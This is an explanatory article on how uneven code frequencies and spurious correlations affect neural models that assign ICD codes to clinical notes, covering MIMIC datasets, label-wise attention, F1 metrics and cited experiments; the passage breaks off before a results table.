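# Label imbalance and shortcut learning in neural models that assign medical codes to clinical text

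## Medical coding, uneven code counts and what counts as a shortcut

Medical coding, also called clinical coding, is the work of translating a patient's record into entries from a standard list, usually the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The ICD gives every diagnosis a short code, such as I10 for ordinary high blood pressure. Hospitals bill with these codes, and researchers and health authorities use them to count diseases. Since about 2017, most attempts to automate coding have relied on neural networks that learn from old records and the codes human coders assigned to them. A few codes appear in a large share of these records while thousands appear only once or twice, which machine-learning researchers call label imbalance. A network trained on such data can score well by using shortcuts, which are decision rules that have little to do with the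 content of the note and stop working when the data change.

Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) describe coding in a typical US hospital in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*. The doctor writes a discharge summary when the patient leaves, and a coder then reviews the record and assigns ICD codes, which place the stay in a payment group with a fixed rate. In *Automated clinical coding*, Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) report that coders in Scotland spend seven or eight minutes on a case and that accuracy in the UK averages about 83%, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%. Coders may not infer a condition that nobody wrote down, even from a test result that points to it, as Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*. Accounts differ on uncertain diagnoses. Searle and colleagues treat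 a "possible" diagnosis as uncodable, whereas Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026), in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, cite ICD-10 guidelines that require coders to code it for inpatients but not for outpatients.

### One note and its codes

Take an invented discharge summary, much shorter than a real one:

> Admitted with four days of fever and dry cough. Chest X-ray showed pneumonia. Keeps two parrots; blood tests confirmed psittacosis. Treated with doxycycline and recovered. Past history: type 2 diabetes, controlled by diet; hyperlipidemia. Discharged home. Follow-up in pulmonary clinic.

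A coder would assign three ICD-10 codes: A70 for psittacosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from birds; E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications; and E78.5 for hyperlipidemia, or raised blood fats. A70 also covers the pneumonia, so it needs no separate code. J18.9, pneumonia with an unspecified organism, would be a mistake because the blood tests identified the organism.

Medical coding is a multi-label classification task, in which a model takes in text and outputs a separate yes or no for every code on the list. The largest public ICD-10 dataset contains 26,096 codes, so the correct output for the invented note is yes for three codes and no for the other 26,093. Real notes in that dataset average 1,662 words and 16 codes (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023, *Mimic-IV-ICD*), so fewer than one in a thousand of the correct answers is yes.

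### The standard model

Most current coding networks build on an idea from Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. They reasoned that the evidence for a code is usually a short snippet that can appear anywhere in the note, and that different codes need different snippets. Their network, CAML, therefore weights the words of the note separately for each code. Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, combined this label-wise attention with a language model pretrained on biomedical text. *Code Like Humans* (2025), a study of coding by teams of language-model agents, still treated PLM-ICD as the leading system.

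PLM-ICD first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its encoder, a pretrained language model, can typically take only 512 tokens at a time, but an average note has about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore cuts the note into segments, encodes each one separately and joins the results. This gives every token a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. H denotes the full set of vectors.

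Label-wise attention turns H into one summary of the note per code:

Z = tanh(VH),  A = softmax(WZ),  D = HAᵀ

V and W are learned matrices. Row i of A holds the weights for code i, one for each token, and the softmax function makes them positive and sum to 1. Dᵢ is the weighted sum of the token vectors and summarizes the note for code i. In a model that works as intended, most of the weight in the row for A70 is on "psittacosis", and most of the weight in the row for E11.9 is on "type 2 diabetes".

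The last step compares each summary with a learned vector Lᵢ for that code:

pᵢ = sigmoid(⟨Lᵢ, Dᵢ⟩)

The inner product is a single score, which the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a score of 1.4 becomes 0.80 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05. CAML also shifts each code's score by its own offset, which is the same for every note. The probabilities need not add up to 1, so the model can assign any number of codes to one note.

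Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over all codes, where p is the model's predicted probability for a code and y is 1 if the coder assigned that code and 0 if not. Nearly all the terms in the average are for codes the coder did not assign.

Huang and colleagues showed why the separate weighting matters. They compared an attention-based model with a standard BERT language model, which compresses each segment into one summary used for all codes. On the 50 most common codes, BERT scored fairly close to the attention-based model (65.4% against 71.5% on micro-F1, a score explained below). On the full list of 8,921 codes, it scored far lower, at 40.9% against 57.5%.

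A model assigns a code when the code's predicted probability exceeds a decision threshold. Gan and colleagues complain that many studies set this threshold at 0.5 for every code without giving a reason. A 2023 replication study led by Joakim Edin found that most models did markedly worse without a tuned threshold, and it used the single value for each model that maximized micro-F1. Gan and colleagues also object to this approach, because one threshold for all codes ignores how common each code is and how serious a mistake on it would be.

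### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

Precision is the share of predicted codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the model predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of incorrect predictions and FN the number of missed codes.

Suppose a test set has only two codes. Hypertension applies to 100 notes, and the model finds 80 of them, misses 20 and wrongly assigns the code to 20 other notes, for an F1 of 160/200 = 0.80. Psittacosis applies to two notes, and the model never predicts it, for an F1 of 0. Micro-F1 pools all the assignments before calculating, which gives 160 / (160 + 20 + 22) = 0.79. Macro-F1 averages the two codes' scores, which gives (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40. Compared with the F1 for hypertension alone, missing both psittacosis notes lowers micro-F1 by about 0.01 and macro-F1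 by 0.40.

Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that, on real data, a system that was perfect on the 500 most common codes and ignored the other 8,400 or so would reach a micro-F1 of 0.842 but a macro-F1 of 0.052.

Macro-F1 also depends heavily on which codes the test includes, so a score means little without its code list. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) quotes two sets of results for PLM-ICD on the same ICD-10 source. Macro-F1 was 21.1% on about 8,000 codes with at least ten occurrences and 4.9% on all 26,000, while micro-F1 hardly differed, at 58.5% and 57.0%. The two sets of results come from different groups that prepared the data differently, but most of the gap in macro-F1 must come from the rare codes that only one group kept.

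### The MIMIC datasets

Nearly all of this research uses MIMIC, a family of public databases containing de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, all with ICD-9 codes. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and adds the emergency department. It spans the American switch to ICD-10 in 2015, so researchers split it into ICD-9 and ICD-10 sets. The first three columns of figures below come from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding*; the last comes from Liu and Nguyen.

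| Dataset | Notes | Codes per note | Distinct codes | Codes with 10 or more occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (ICD-9) | 52,726 | 15.9 | 8,921 | about 3,700 |
| MIMIC-IV (ICD-9) | 209,352 | 13.3 | 11,331 | about 6,000 |
| MIMIC-IV (ICD-10) | 122,309 | 16.1 | 26,096 | about 8,000 |

The counts include procedure codes as well as diagnosis codes. The ICD-10 set has 16,155 diagnosis codes, according to *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), and its notes come from about 66,000 patients, many of whom had more than one hospital stay. Researchers therefore usually split the data by patient, so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

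About 70% of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes occur fewer than ten times. Liu and Nguyen give 69.6%, and Chen and colleagues round it to "over 70%". Nguyen and colleagues found that half of the codes label three notes or fewer. In the usual split, 866 codes never appear in the training portion, so a model that learns only from labeled notes has no examples of them to learn from.

The 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III make up about a third of all code assignments, and 94% of stays have at least one of them. But Gan and colleagues found no stay whose codes all came from those 50, and the 800 most common codes include every code assigned in only about a fifth of stays. Researchers call the many rare codes the long tail. Each is seldom used, but almost every patient's record contains some of them.

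### Why the counts are so uneven

Disease prevalence explains much of the skew, since diabetes, for example, is far more common than psittacosis. The choice of hospital also contributes. Intensive-care records contain severe cases with many complications, as Ji, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding*, whereas a general practitioner's records would carry mostly general codes. A model trained on MIMIC, which comes from one Boston hospital, learns that hospital's case mix.

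The classification system itself increases the number of rare codes. The American version of ICD-10 has around 68,000 diagnosis codes, about five times as many as its predecessor. That is why the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV has more than twice as many codes as the ICD-9 part, despite having far fewer notes. Many of its codes are rare because they specify a site, cause or stage, rather than because the underlying disease is unusual.

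A code's count also depends partly on whether hospitals have a financial reason to record it. Edin and colleagues write that US hospitals employ dedicated coders and are paid for all diagnoses, while Danish hospitals are paid mainly for the primary diagnosis and procedures. They report a median of fourteen codes per patient in the Boston hospital's emergency data and two in Danish emergency departments. Danish hospitals also earn the same for any diabetes code, whether or not it specifies the type. In a sample of 50 Danish records that had the unspecified code but for which the model favored a specific one, 37 stated the type outright.

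### Errors in the labels

Researchers usually treat the coders' choices as the correct answers, but nobody has systematically rechecked MIMIC-III's codes. Searle and colleagues estimated that doing so would cost about $316,000. Instead, they used an automatic tool to search the diagnosis lists in the discharge summaries for 400 common codes, then compared the results with the codes on file. They concluded that coders had under-recorded some of the most frequent codes by up to 35%. That figure depends on the tool's accuracy, although human checkers agreed with 88% of a sample of the additional codes it found.

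Some notes also have the opposite error, carrying codes for conditions they never mention. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan give the example of a note that has a lung cancer code but contains no finding of cancer, only references to an oncology follow-up and a tumor board discussion. They had a large language model check every code on 10,000 MIMIC-IV notes and delete those without support in the text. Six coding models then scored higher on micro-F1. That gain is hard to interpret because the deletions changed the test answers as well as the training data, and the team had not yet checked the language model's decisions by hand.

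A code without support in the discharge summary may still be correct, because coders can also consult laboratory results, radiology reports and other documents. Most coding models receive only the summary, so in training such a code has the same effect as an incorrect one: the model can only learn to predict it from something other than evidence. Edin and colleagues sampled 50 Danish records with a heart failure code to which their model gave low confidence, and 31 contained no clear evidence of heart failure. Where documentation was routinely incomplete, the model had learned to predict codes from administrative details in the note.

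### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental pattern in the data changes. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added such patterns to reviews to test whether language models would learn them. They inserted the word "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, all of the five-star ones and a rising share of those in between, then trained BERT to predict the stars. Accuracy was 63% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% on reviews with the pattern reversed. The experiment shows that an encoder of the kind used in medical coding can rely on an irrelevant word. It did not test coding models on real notes, where several kinds of pattern could act as shortcuts.

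A model takes a frequency shortcut when it favors or rejects a code because of how often the code occurred in training, when it should have relied on the text. ("Frequency" here means code counts, whereas in computer vision the same term refers to image frequencies.) On the invented note, the model would choose J18.9, the common pneumonia code, over A70. A code's label prior is the share of training notes that carry it. Relying on the prior is sensible when the text leaves a question open, so J18.9 would have been right if the note had said only "pneumonia". Because the note also says "psittacosis", relying on the prior here is a shortcut.

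A co-occurrence shortcut means predicting a condition from others that usually accompany it. The invented patient has type 2 diabetes and hyperlipidemia, and many such patients also have high blood pressure, so a model might add I10. A doctor might suspect the same thing, but the note doesn't mention blood pressure and a coder may not add the code. Label-wise attention doesn't prevent this shortcut, because the row of weights for I10 can concentrate on "type 2 diabetes". Edin and colleagues reviewed 50 records in which their model had predicted hypertension and the coders had not. In 16% of them, the model had inferred hypertension from related conditions or symptoms. In 74%, the record mentioned hypertension explicitly and the coders had missed it.

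Co-occurrence is still real medical information, and some researchers deliberately give it to their models. Chen and colleagues calculate how often each common code appears alongside each rare code, and use those proportions to enrich the model's representation of the rare code. Their example is urea cycle disorder, a rare inherited disease that often triggers acidosis. The full system, which also uses code descriptions written by a language model, raised the best macro-F1 on MIMIC-III from 11.4% to 14.2%. Co-occurrence becomes a faulty shortcut when a model assigns a code because a companion condition is present, even though the text lacks evidence for the code itself.

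A spurious token is a word that correlates with a code in the training notes but is not evidence for it. If most patients sent to the pulmonary clinic have chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the last line of the invented note could lead the model to add J44.9, the code for that disease. The phrase "oncology follow-up" could likewise lead it to add a code for lung cancer. Drug names are a borderline case. In 13 of the 50 Danish diabetes records, the model inferred the type of diabetes from a prescription for metformin, a standard drug for type 2. That inference is medically reasonable, but it does not justify a code under the rule that Searle and colleagues describe.

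### Shortcuts, scarcity and difficulty

Suppose a model leaves A70 off the invented note. It may have learned that "psittacosis" indicates A70 but still kept the probability below the threshold because the code is so rare, which would be a frequency shortcut. Or the word may have appeared in only two training notes, and the model never learned what it signifies, which is scarcity. The case itself may also be hard. If the note had contained only "atypical pneumonia, exposure to birds, serology pending", coders might have disagreed too. Lowering the threshold could fix the frequency shortcut and adding examples could fix the scarcity, but neither would help much with an ambiguous note.

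Danish data help to distinguish the effect of having few examples from that of a preference for common codes. Edin and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 50,000 to 1.8 million patients. If the smaller sets were representative samples, each code's share of the notes stayed about the same while the number of examples grew 36-fold. Macro-F1 over broad disease categories rose from 25.6% to 47.3%. A fixed preference for common codes cannot account for that rise, so a shortage of examples must explain a good part of the poor scores on rare codes.

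Some codes are hard to predict even with plenty of training examples. Among categories with more than 1,000 training occurrences, mean F1 was below 0.5 for those used mostly as secondary diagnoses and above 0.7 for those that were typically the primary diagnosis. Some of this apparent difficulty comes from the labels. Danish coders often leave out suicide-related behavior, and the model found only 21% of the coded cases at the standard threshold. It had still relied on the right words, including explicit mentions of suicide, and lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised the share it found to 64.5%. It also flagged 917 further cases, and reviewers judged 43 of a sample of 50 to be genuine. Edin and colleagues concluded that missing codes in the training data had led the model to assign low probabilities to evidence it could recognize. A frequency shortcut would produce much the same results, so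 a low probability despite clear evidence does not by itself prove that the model prefers common codes.

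## How uneven code counts shape what a model learns

A coding network learns how often coders assign each code and which words in a note point to it. Frequency is far easier to learn, because every training note helps to show how common a code such as A70 (psittacosis) is, but only the few notes that carry A70 show how clinicians describe the disease.

### The best prediction without any text

Take the binary cross-entropy for one code and suppose that the network cannot see the note, so it has to give the same probability p every time. Let π stand for the code's label prior. Notes with the code cost −log p each and the others cost −log(1 − p), so the average loss is

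L(p) = −π log p − (1 − π) log(1 − p)

The slope of this function is −π/p + (1 − π)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = π. The best blind prediction is therefore the label prior itself. The score that the sigmoid function turns into π is

b = log(π / (1 − π))

Suppose that 16,000 of 40,000 training notes carry I10, the code for high blood pressure, and 10 carry A70, the code for Chlamydia psittaci infection. The share of notes with the code, π, is 0.4 for I10 and 0.00025 for A70. The log-odds, b = ln(π/(1 − π)), are about −0.4 for I10 and −8.3 for A70.

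The blind prediction gives a loss of 0.67 per note on I10 (high blood pressure) but only 0.0023 on A70 (psittacosis). Learning to recognize psittacosis perfectly could therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.0023 per note, about 290 times less than the possible reduction for high blood pressure. A network can reach a very low average loss without learning anything about most of its codes.

Some networks learn the blind prediction first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for simple linear networks with an offset like CAML's. It also reports that image classifiers' early outputs matched the average label whatever the image showed. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, and what all the examples share is a stronger pattern than their differences. Human volunteers who practiced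 a similar task for three days also based their early answers on how common each label was. Features that all the inputs share can replace an explicit offset, and discharge summaries have much in common. None of these experiments used clinical text, and the proofs are for squared error rather than cross-entropy.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Once the network can read the note, Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the text with the label prior. In log-odds form it is a sum:

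log [P(code | note) / P(no code | note)] = log [P(note | code) / P(note | no code)] + b

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the note's text is for a patient with the code than for one without it. True probabilities minimize the expected cross-entropy, so an ideal network's score would equal this sum.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model assigns the code when the sum is above zero, so the likelihood ratio must exceed (1 − π)/π. For I10 that is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For A70 it is 39,990/10, or about 4,000.

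| Notes with the code, out of 40,000 | Label prior | Score without text (b) | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.00025 | −8.3 | 3,999 |
| 3 | 0.000075 | −9.5 | 13,332 |

An explicit diagnosis can be strong enough evidence even for a rare code. Suppose the word "psittacosis" appears in nine of the ten A70 notes and in four other notes, where doctors considered the disease and ruled it out. The word's likelihood ratio is about 9,000, and 9 of the 13 notes that contain it, or 69%, carry the code. A weaker clue with a ratio of 100, such as a mention of pet birds, raises the probability of A70 to only about 2%, whereas a clue of the same strength for I10 would raise that code's probability to more than 98%.

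Lowering the threshold to 0.05, the value that recovered many suicide-related cases in the Danish study, reduces the necessary ratio for A70 by a factor of 19, to about 210.

Each code has its own sigmoid, so the codes do not compete directly. If a model adds J18.9 to the invented note and leaves out A70, it has made two separate errors. The word "pneumonia" was enough for the model to assign J18.9, a common code that requires little evidence, but the evidence for A70 did not meet that rarer code's higher requirement.

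### What training does to a rare code

Gradient descent reaches these scores through many small corrections. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a code's score is p − 1 for a note with the code (a positive) and p for a note without it (a negative), so positives raise the score and negatives lower it.

If A70 starts at a score of 0, p is 0.5. The ten positives then push the score up with a total force of 5, and the 39,990 negatives push it down with a total force of 19,995. The score drops until the two forces are equal at p = π, where each is about 10 and the score is b.

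At this point each positive pushes the score about 4,000 times as hard as each negative. The rare code therefore still affects training, and any word that the ten A70 notes share will get a strong upward push. But these pushes are infrequent. If each update uses 16 notes, one pass through the data takes 2,500 updates. At most ten of those include an A70 note, and the rest can only lower the score.

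Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*, compared the gradients from positive and negative examples in a network that finds objects in photographs. Their dataset has 1,230 categories, some of which appear in ten images or fewer. The gradients from positives were larger on average than those from negatives for frequent categories, and smaller for rare ones. The team then trained the network without the gradients that lower a less frequent category's score when the object belongs to another category. Average precision rose from 7.2% to 11.3% on rare categories and barely changed on frequent ones (25.4% and 25.1%). Those gradients were therefore a cause of the poor results on rare categories, though evidently not the only one.

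The imbalance also delays learning. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) describes a "minority initial drop", in which performance on the rare class gets worse at the start of training because the gain on the common class outweighs the loss on the rare one. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern on a range of datasets, where the share of rare-class examples the network recognized fell to 0% in the early passes and then recovered. The harm was small where the classes were easy to tell apart, and worse where the rare class also had few examples in absolute terms, as in a dataset with 7 rare examples out of 281. By this account, a rare code with an unmistakable name should suffer less than one that coders must infer from several findings.

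The length of the delay depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words more slowly than frequent ones, and that Adam, a common choice for language models, is less sensitive to word frequency. Adam changes the speed of learning but not the minimum of the loss, so b stays the same.

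The optimizer also affects whether common classes get larger weights in the last layer, a pattern researchers have used to detect a preference for those classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, trained image classifiers on data in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Common classes had larger weights after training with momentum-based gradient descent, but this relationship disappeared or reversed with Adam. The size of a code's weight vector is therefore poor evidence of a frequency shortcut.

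### Words that fit a rare code by chance

The strong upward push from a few positives applies to every word those notes share, relevant or not. Suppose 5,000 words have nothing to do with psittacosis (code A70), and each appears in 10% of all notes. If only three notes carry A70, each word has a 0.1³, or one in 1,000, probability of appearing in all three, so about five of the words will do so by chance. With 100 positive notes, the probability for each word falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so almost certainly none will appear in all of them. Half the codes in the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV have three or fewer positive notes.

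Each of these five words has a likelihood ratio of only 10, far short of the 13,332 needed for a code with three positives, but together they are enough. If the words occur independently, only one note in 100,000 contains all five, so most likely none of the other 39,997 notes does. The network can therefore fit its three A70 notes perfectly with words like "daughter" and "Tuesday". The next psittacosis patient's note will almost certainly lack that combination, and the model will miss the code. Chance words like these lead to missed rare codes more than to false alarms.

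The disease name is statistically a much better clue than the five words that the notes share by chance. If "psittacosis" appears in one note in 10,000, the probability that it appears in three particular notes by chance is one in a trillion. But the loss doesn't account for this probability, and it can fall just as far if the model relies on the five chance words. A pretrained encoder may make the model more likely to use the disease name, because the encoder has already been trained on medical text containing it.

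Adding positive notes quickly eliminates words that match the code perfectly by chance, but partial matches persist longer. With ten A70 notes, almost certainly none of the 5,000 words appears in all of them, but about eight will appear in at least five. Real notes are less favorable than this calculation assumes, because words tend to occur together and three notes with the same rare code may describe three stays of one patient. Any paragraph that doctors copied from one stay to the next would then match the code perfectly.

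Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, make a similar argument about image classifiers. They consider an irrelevant feature that half of all examples have. The probability that it takes the same value in all n positives is 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for three positives and one in 512 for ten. Additional negatives can correct a model that treats the feature as a sign of the label, because the feature is just as common without the label. In the coding example, "daughter" appears in plenty of notes without A70. Negatives are less useful against a combination of words that almost never occurs among them.

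Their experiments also help separate the effects of scarcity from those of imbalance, because the number of positive examples and the ratio of negatives to positives were varied independently. The table gives F1 scores for ordinary training on two tasks with celebrity photographs and one with medical images.

| Task | 100 positives, ratio 10 | 100 positives, ratio 30 | 200 positives, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
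| Smiling or not | 77.2% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Male or not | 82.3% | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Medical images | 86.9% | 85.3% | 92.0% |

Tripling the ratio of negatives to positives lowered scores by two to four points, while doubling the number of positives raised them by four to seven. In this range, having too few positives hurt performance more than having too many negatives. Rare codes lie far outside this range, with ratios in the thousands.

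In another test, the hospital an image came from was a misleading cue, because one hospital supplied 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the classifier relied partly on the hospital's typical color saturation, and its average accuracy across the four combinations of label and hospital was lowest. A moderate surplus of negatives improved accuracy, but at 30 negatives per positive it fell again. Some imbalance can therefore weaken a shortcut, if it comes from adding informative negatives rather than removing positives.

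Not every misleading word is an accident of small numbers. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, showed that when the way people write or collect texts ties a word to a label, a larger sample from the same source doesn't loosen the tie. A million more notes from the same hospital would only show the link between the pulmonary clinic and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease more clearly. To find such words they used a standard statistic:

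z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. Because z grows with the square root of n, a very common word that is weakly associated with a label can have a higher z than a rare word that is strongly associated with it.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, using a strict cutoff because they were testing 28,000 words. Many words exceeded the cutoff, and "for", "to" and "there" were among the highest-scoring. They then gave a trained language model single-word inputs. On average, high-scoring words made the model 8 to 15 percentage points more confident in the associated label than low-scoring words did, although the difference was only about 2 points on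 a second dataset. Language models can therefore learn weak associations as well as strong ones.

Gardner and colleagues treat every association between a single word and a label as spurious because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects that these associations are not all alike. Medical coding supports this objection because the word "psittacosis" is informative on its own, and a good model should use it. The test can identify the words associated with a code, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which of them are evidence for it.

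### Is it a mistake to use base rates?

A preference for common codes can be correct inference, because Bayes' rule includes the prior probability of each code. Suppose that all ten A70 notes and 1% of the others, or about 400, mention pet birds. A model that treated A70 as equally likely to be present or absent before reading a note would assign it to all 410 or so and be wrong about 400 of them. A model that used A70's actual frequency as the prior would avoid those errors.

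The objection holds as long as the mix of codes stays the same and the model still gives the text its proper weight. Suppose an outbreak raises the number of psittacosis cases from 10 to 1,000 in 40,000 notes. The correct b rises from −8.3 to −3.7. For a note whose text has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the true probability of A70 is now 96%, but a model with the old b still outputs 20%. The meaning of the text hasn't changed, so the model misses the case only because its b is based on an outdated count.

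In principle, one can correct this by subtracting the old b and adding the new one. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that this swap of priors requires the original probabilities to be accurate. The swap also requires that notes with a given code look alike in the old and new settings. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that models generalize poorly on rare classes because a few examples do not show how varied a class is.

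A model can also learn a separate base rate for each source of data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using chest X-rays from two hospital systems. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the rates in the two systems ranged from 5% in both to 9.9% at Mount Sinai in New York and 0.1% at the National Institutes of Health. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new images from both systems and on images from a third, in Indiana.

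| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Score on the same two systems | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. As the hospitals' pneumonia rates diverged, the models scored higher on the hospitals they were trained on and lower on the new one. The overall share of patients with pneumonia stayed the same, so it cannot explain the difference. A separate network identified which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. In the unadjusted data, ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

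Using the hospital's rate to make predictions is statistically sound within the two training hospitals. It is also a shortcut, because it uses no information about the patient's lungs and fails elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases, but the internal scores clearly rise. Discharge summaries might offer similar cues through templates and headings that differ between departments, although Zech and colleagues studied only images.

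A model can fail to weigh the text properly even if nothing changes between training and use. A network trained on ten A70 notes can learn b almost exactly and still underestimate the evidence. In the example above, "psittacosis" should add log 9,000, or about 9.1, to the score. If training stops when the network has learned to add only 5, the score is 5 − 8.3 = −3.3 and the probability is under 4%, instead of 69%. The same shortfall on equally strong evidence for I10 would leave its probability at 99%. Because having too few examples causes the error and the low prior turns it into a missed code, the two effects are hard to tell apart in a model's output.

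Whether base rates help also depends on the goal. Menon and colleagues consider tasks in which each input has exactly one label. A classifier should use the base rates to minimize total errors, but to minimize the error rate averaged equally over labels, it should ignore them and choose the label under which the input is most probable. Micro-F1 and macro-F1 differ in a similar way, so a model can be close to optimal on one and poor on the other. However, macro-F1 also falls when a model makes many false predictions of a rare code.

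### When imbalance strengthens a shortcut

Whether a model learns a shortcut often depends less on how many notes have a code than on how many are exceptions to the misleading pattern. Suppose 1,000 training notes carry J44.9, the code for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and 900 of them mention the pulmonary clinic. The exceptions are the 100 that don't mention it and the notes of clinic patients who have some other disease. Predicting the code from mentions of the clinic gives the wrong answer only on these exceptions, so only they push the model to learn something better.

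Class imbalance and a shortage of exceptions to the shortcut tend to occur together. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found this in the standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. It is almost inevitable for rare codes. If a code has ten positive examples and nine of them mention the same clinic, only one positive example doesn't mention it.

A network will not necessarily ignore the clinic a note came from, even when the note states the diagnosis. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed a similar failure in image classifiers. They trained classifiers to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using image features that were sufficient to do so perfectly on the training data, and added an irrelevant value that imitated a background color. The share of training cases in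 which the color agreed with the label varied from 50% to 100%, but in testing the color always disagreed. Test accuracy fell as that share rose.

The team traced the failure to two effects. One is geometric and would appear even if training ran forever. The other is statistical and comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. In simple tasks with neither effect, the classifiers ignored the color.

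The damage also depends on the task. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the inserted word "honestly" harmed BERT's recognition of emotions much more than its prediction of Yelp ratings. Accuracy on emotions was 91% when the test data followed the training pattern and 20% when the pattern was reversed. When the team replaced the word with a random choice from 15 synonyms, accuracy on the reversed data was 50%. BERT found the more varied cue harder to exploit, which suggests that fixed phrases in a hospital's templates may be riskier than associations that doctors express in varied language.

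Large networks can also handle exceptions by memorizing them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models with enough parameters to fit every training example. In one simulation, they used 3,000 examples, 90% of which followed the shortcut, and made the shortcut a much clearer signal than the real evidence. They gave exceptions extra weight in training and measured the error on whichever group of examples the model handled worst. The best small model had an error of 28.5% on that group, while very large models reached about 55% despite a lower average error.

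The explanation depends on how many examples a model has to memorize under each strategy. A model that follows the shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions, about 300 examples in this simulation. A model that relies on the noisier real evidence has to memorize every example, in any group, where noise makes that evidence misleading. Training favors the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing more examples takes larger weights, so a large model follows the shortcut when exceptions are few and the shortcut is clear. When there were as many exceptions as ordinary examples, large models did better than small ones on the worst group too.

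Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They trained networks to recognize blond hair, which was much more common among the women in the dataset than among the men, and gave extra weight to the exceptions. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the largest ones had more than 60%. The weighting matters because models of every size did badly on the worst group without it, and coding networks usually train without it.

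Despite these results, a bigger coding model is not always worse. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks, which are closer to PLM-ICD, and found that larger ones generally did better on the worst group if the training classes were suitably balanced. They also trained BERT to detect toxic comments, using data with about eight harmless comments for each toxic one, and sampled the toxic ones more often to even out the classes. Accuracy on the worst group collapsed as training went on. They think this probably happened because the network saw the few toxic comments so often that it overfitted to them. A code with only three positive notes gives a model even less variety to learn from.

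### An experiment in which imbalance helped

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the advice to balance the data. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind BERT, on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The task was to say whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

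The researchers varied r, the share of the 16,384 training lists in which the shortcut gave the right answer. At r = 0.5, the shortcut was no better than chance. They then tested each network on 2,048 lists in which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. A network counted as having learned the real rule if it got all of these lists right at any checkpoint during 15,000 passes through the training data. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded in each setting.

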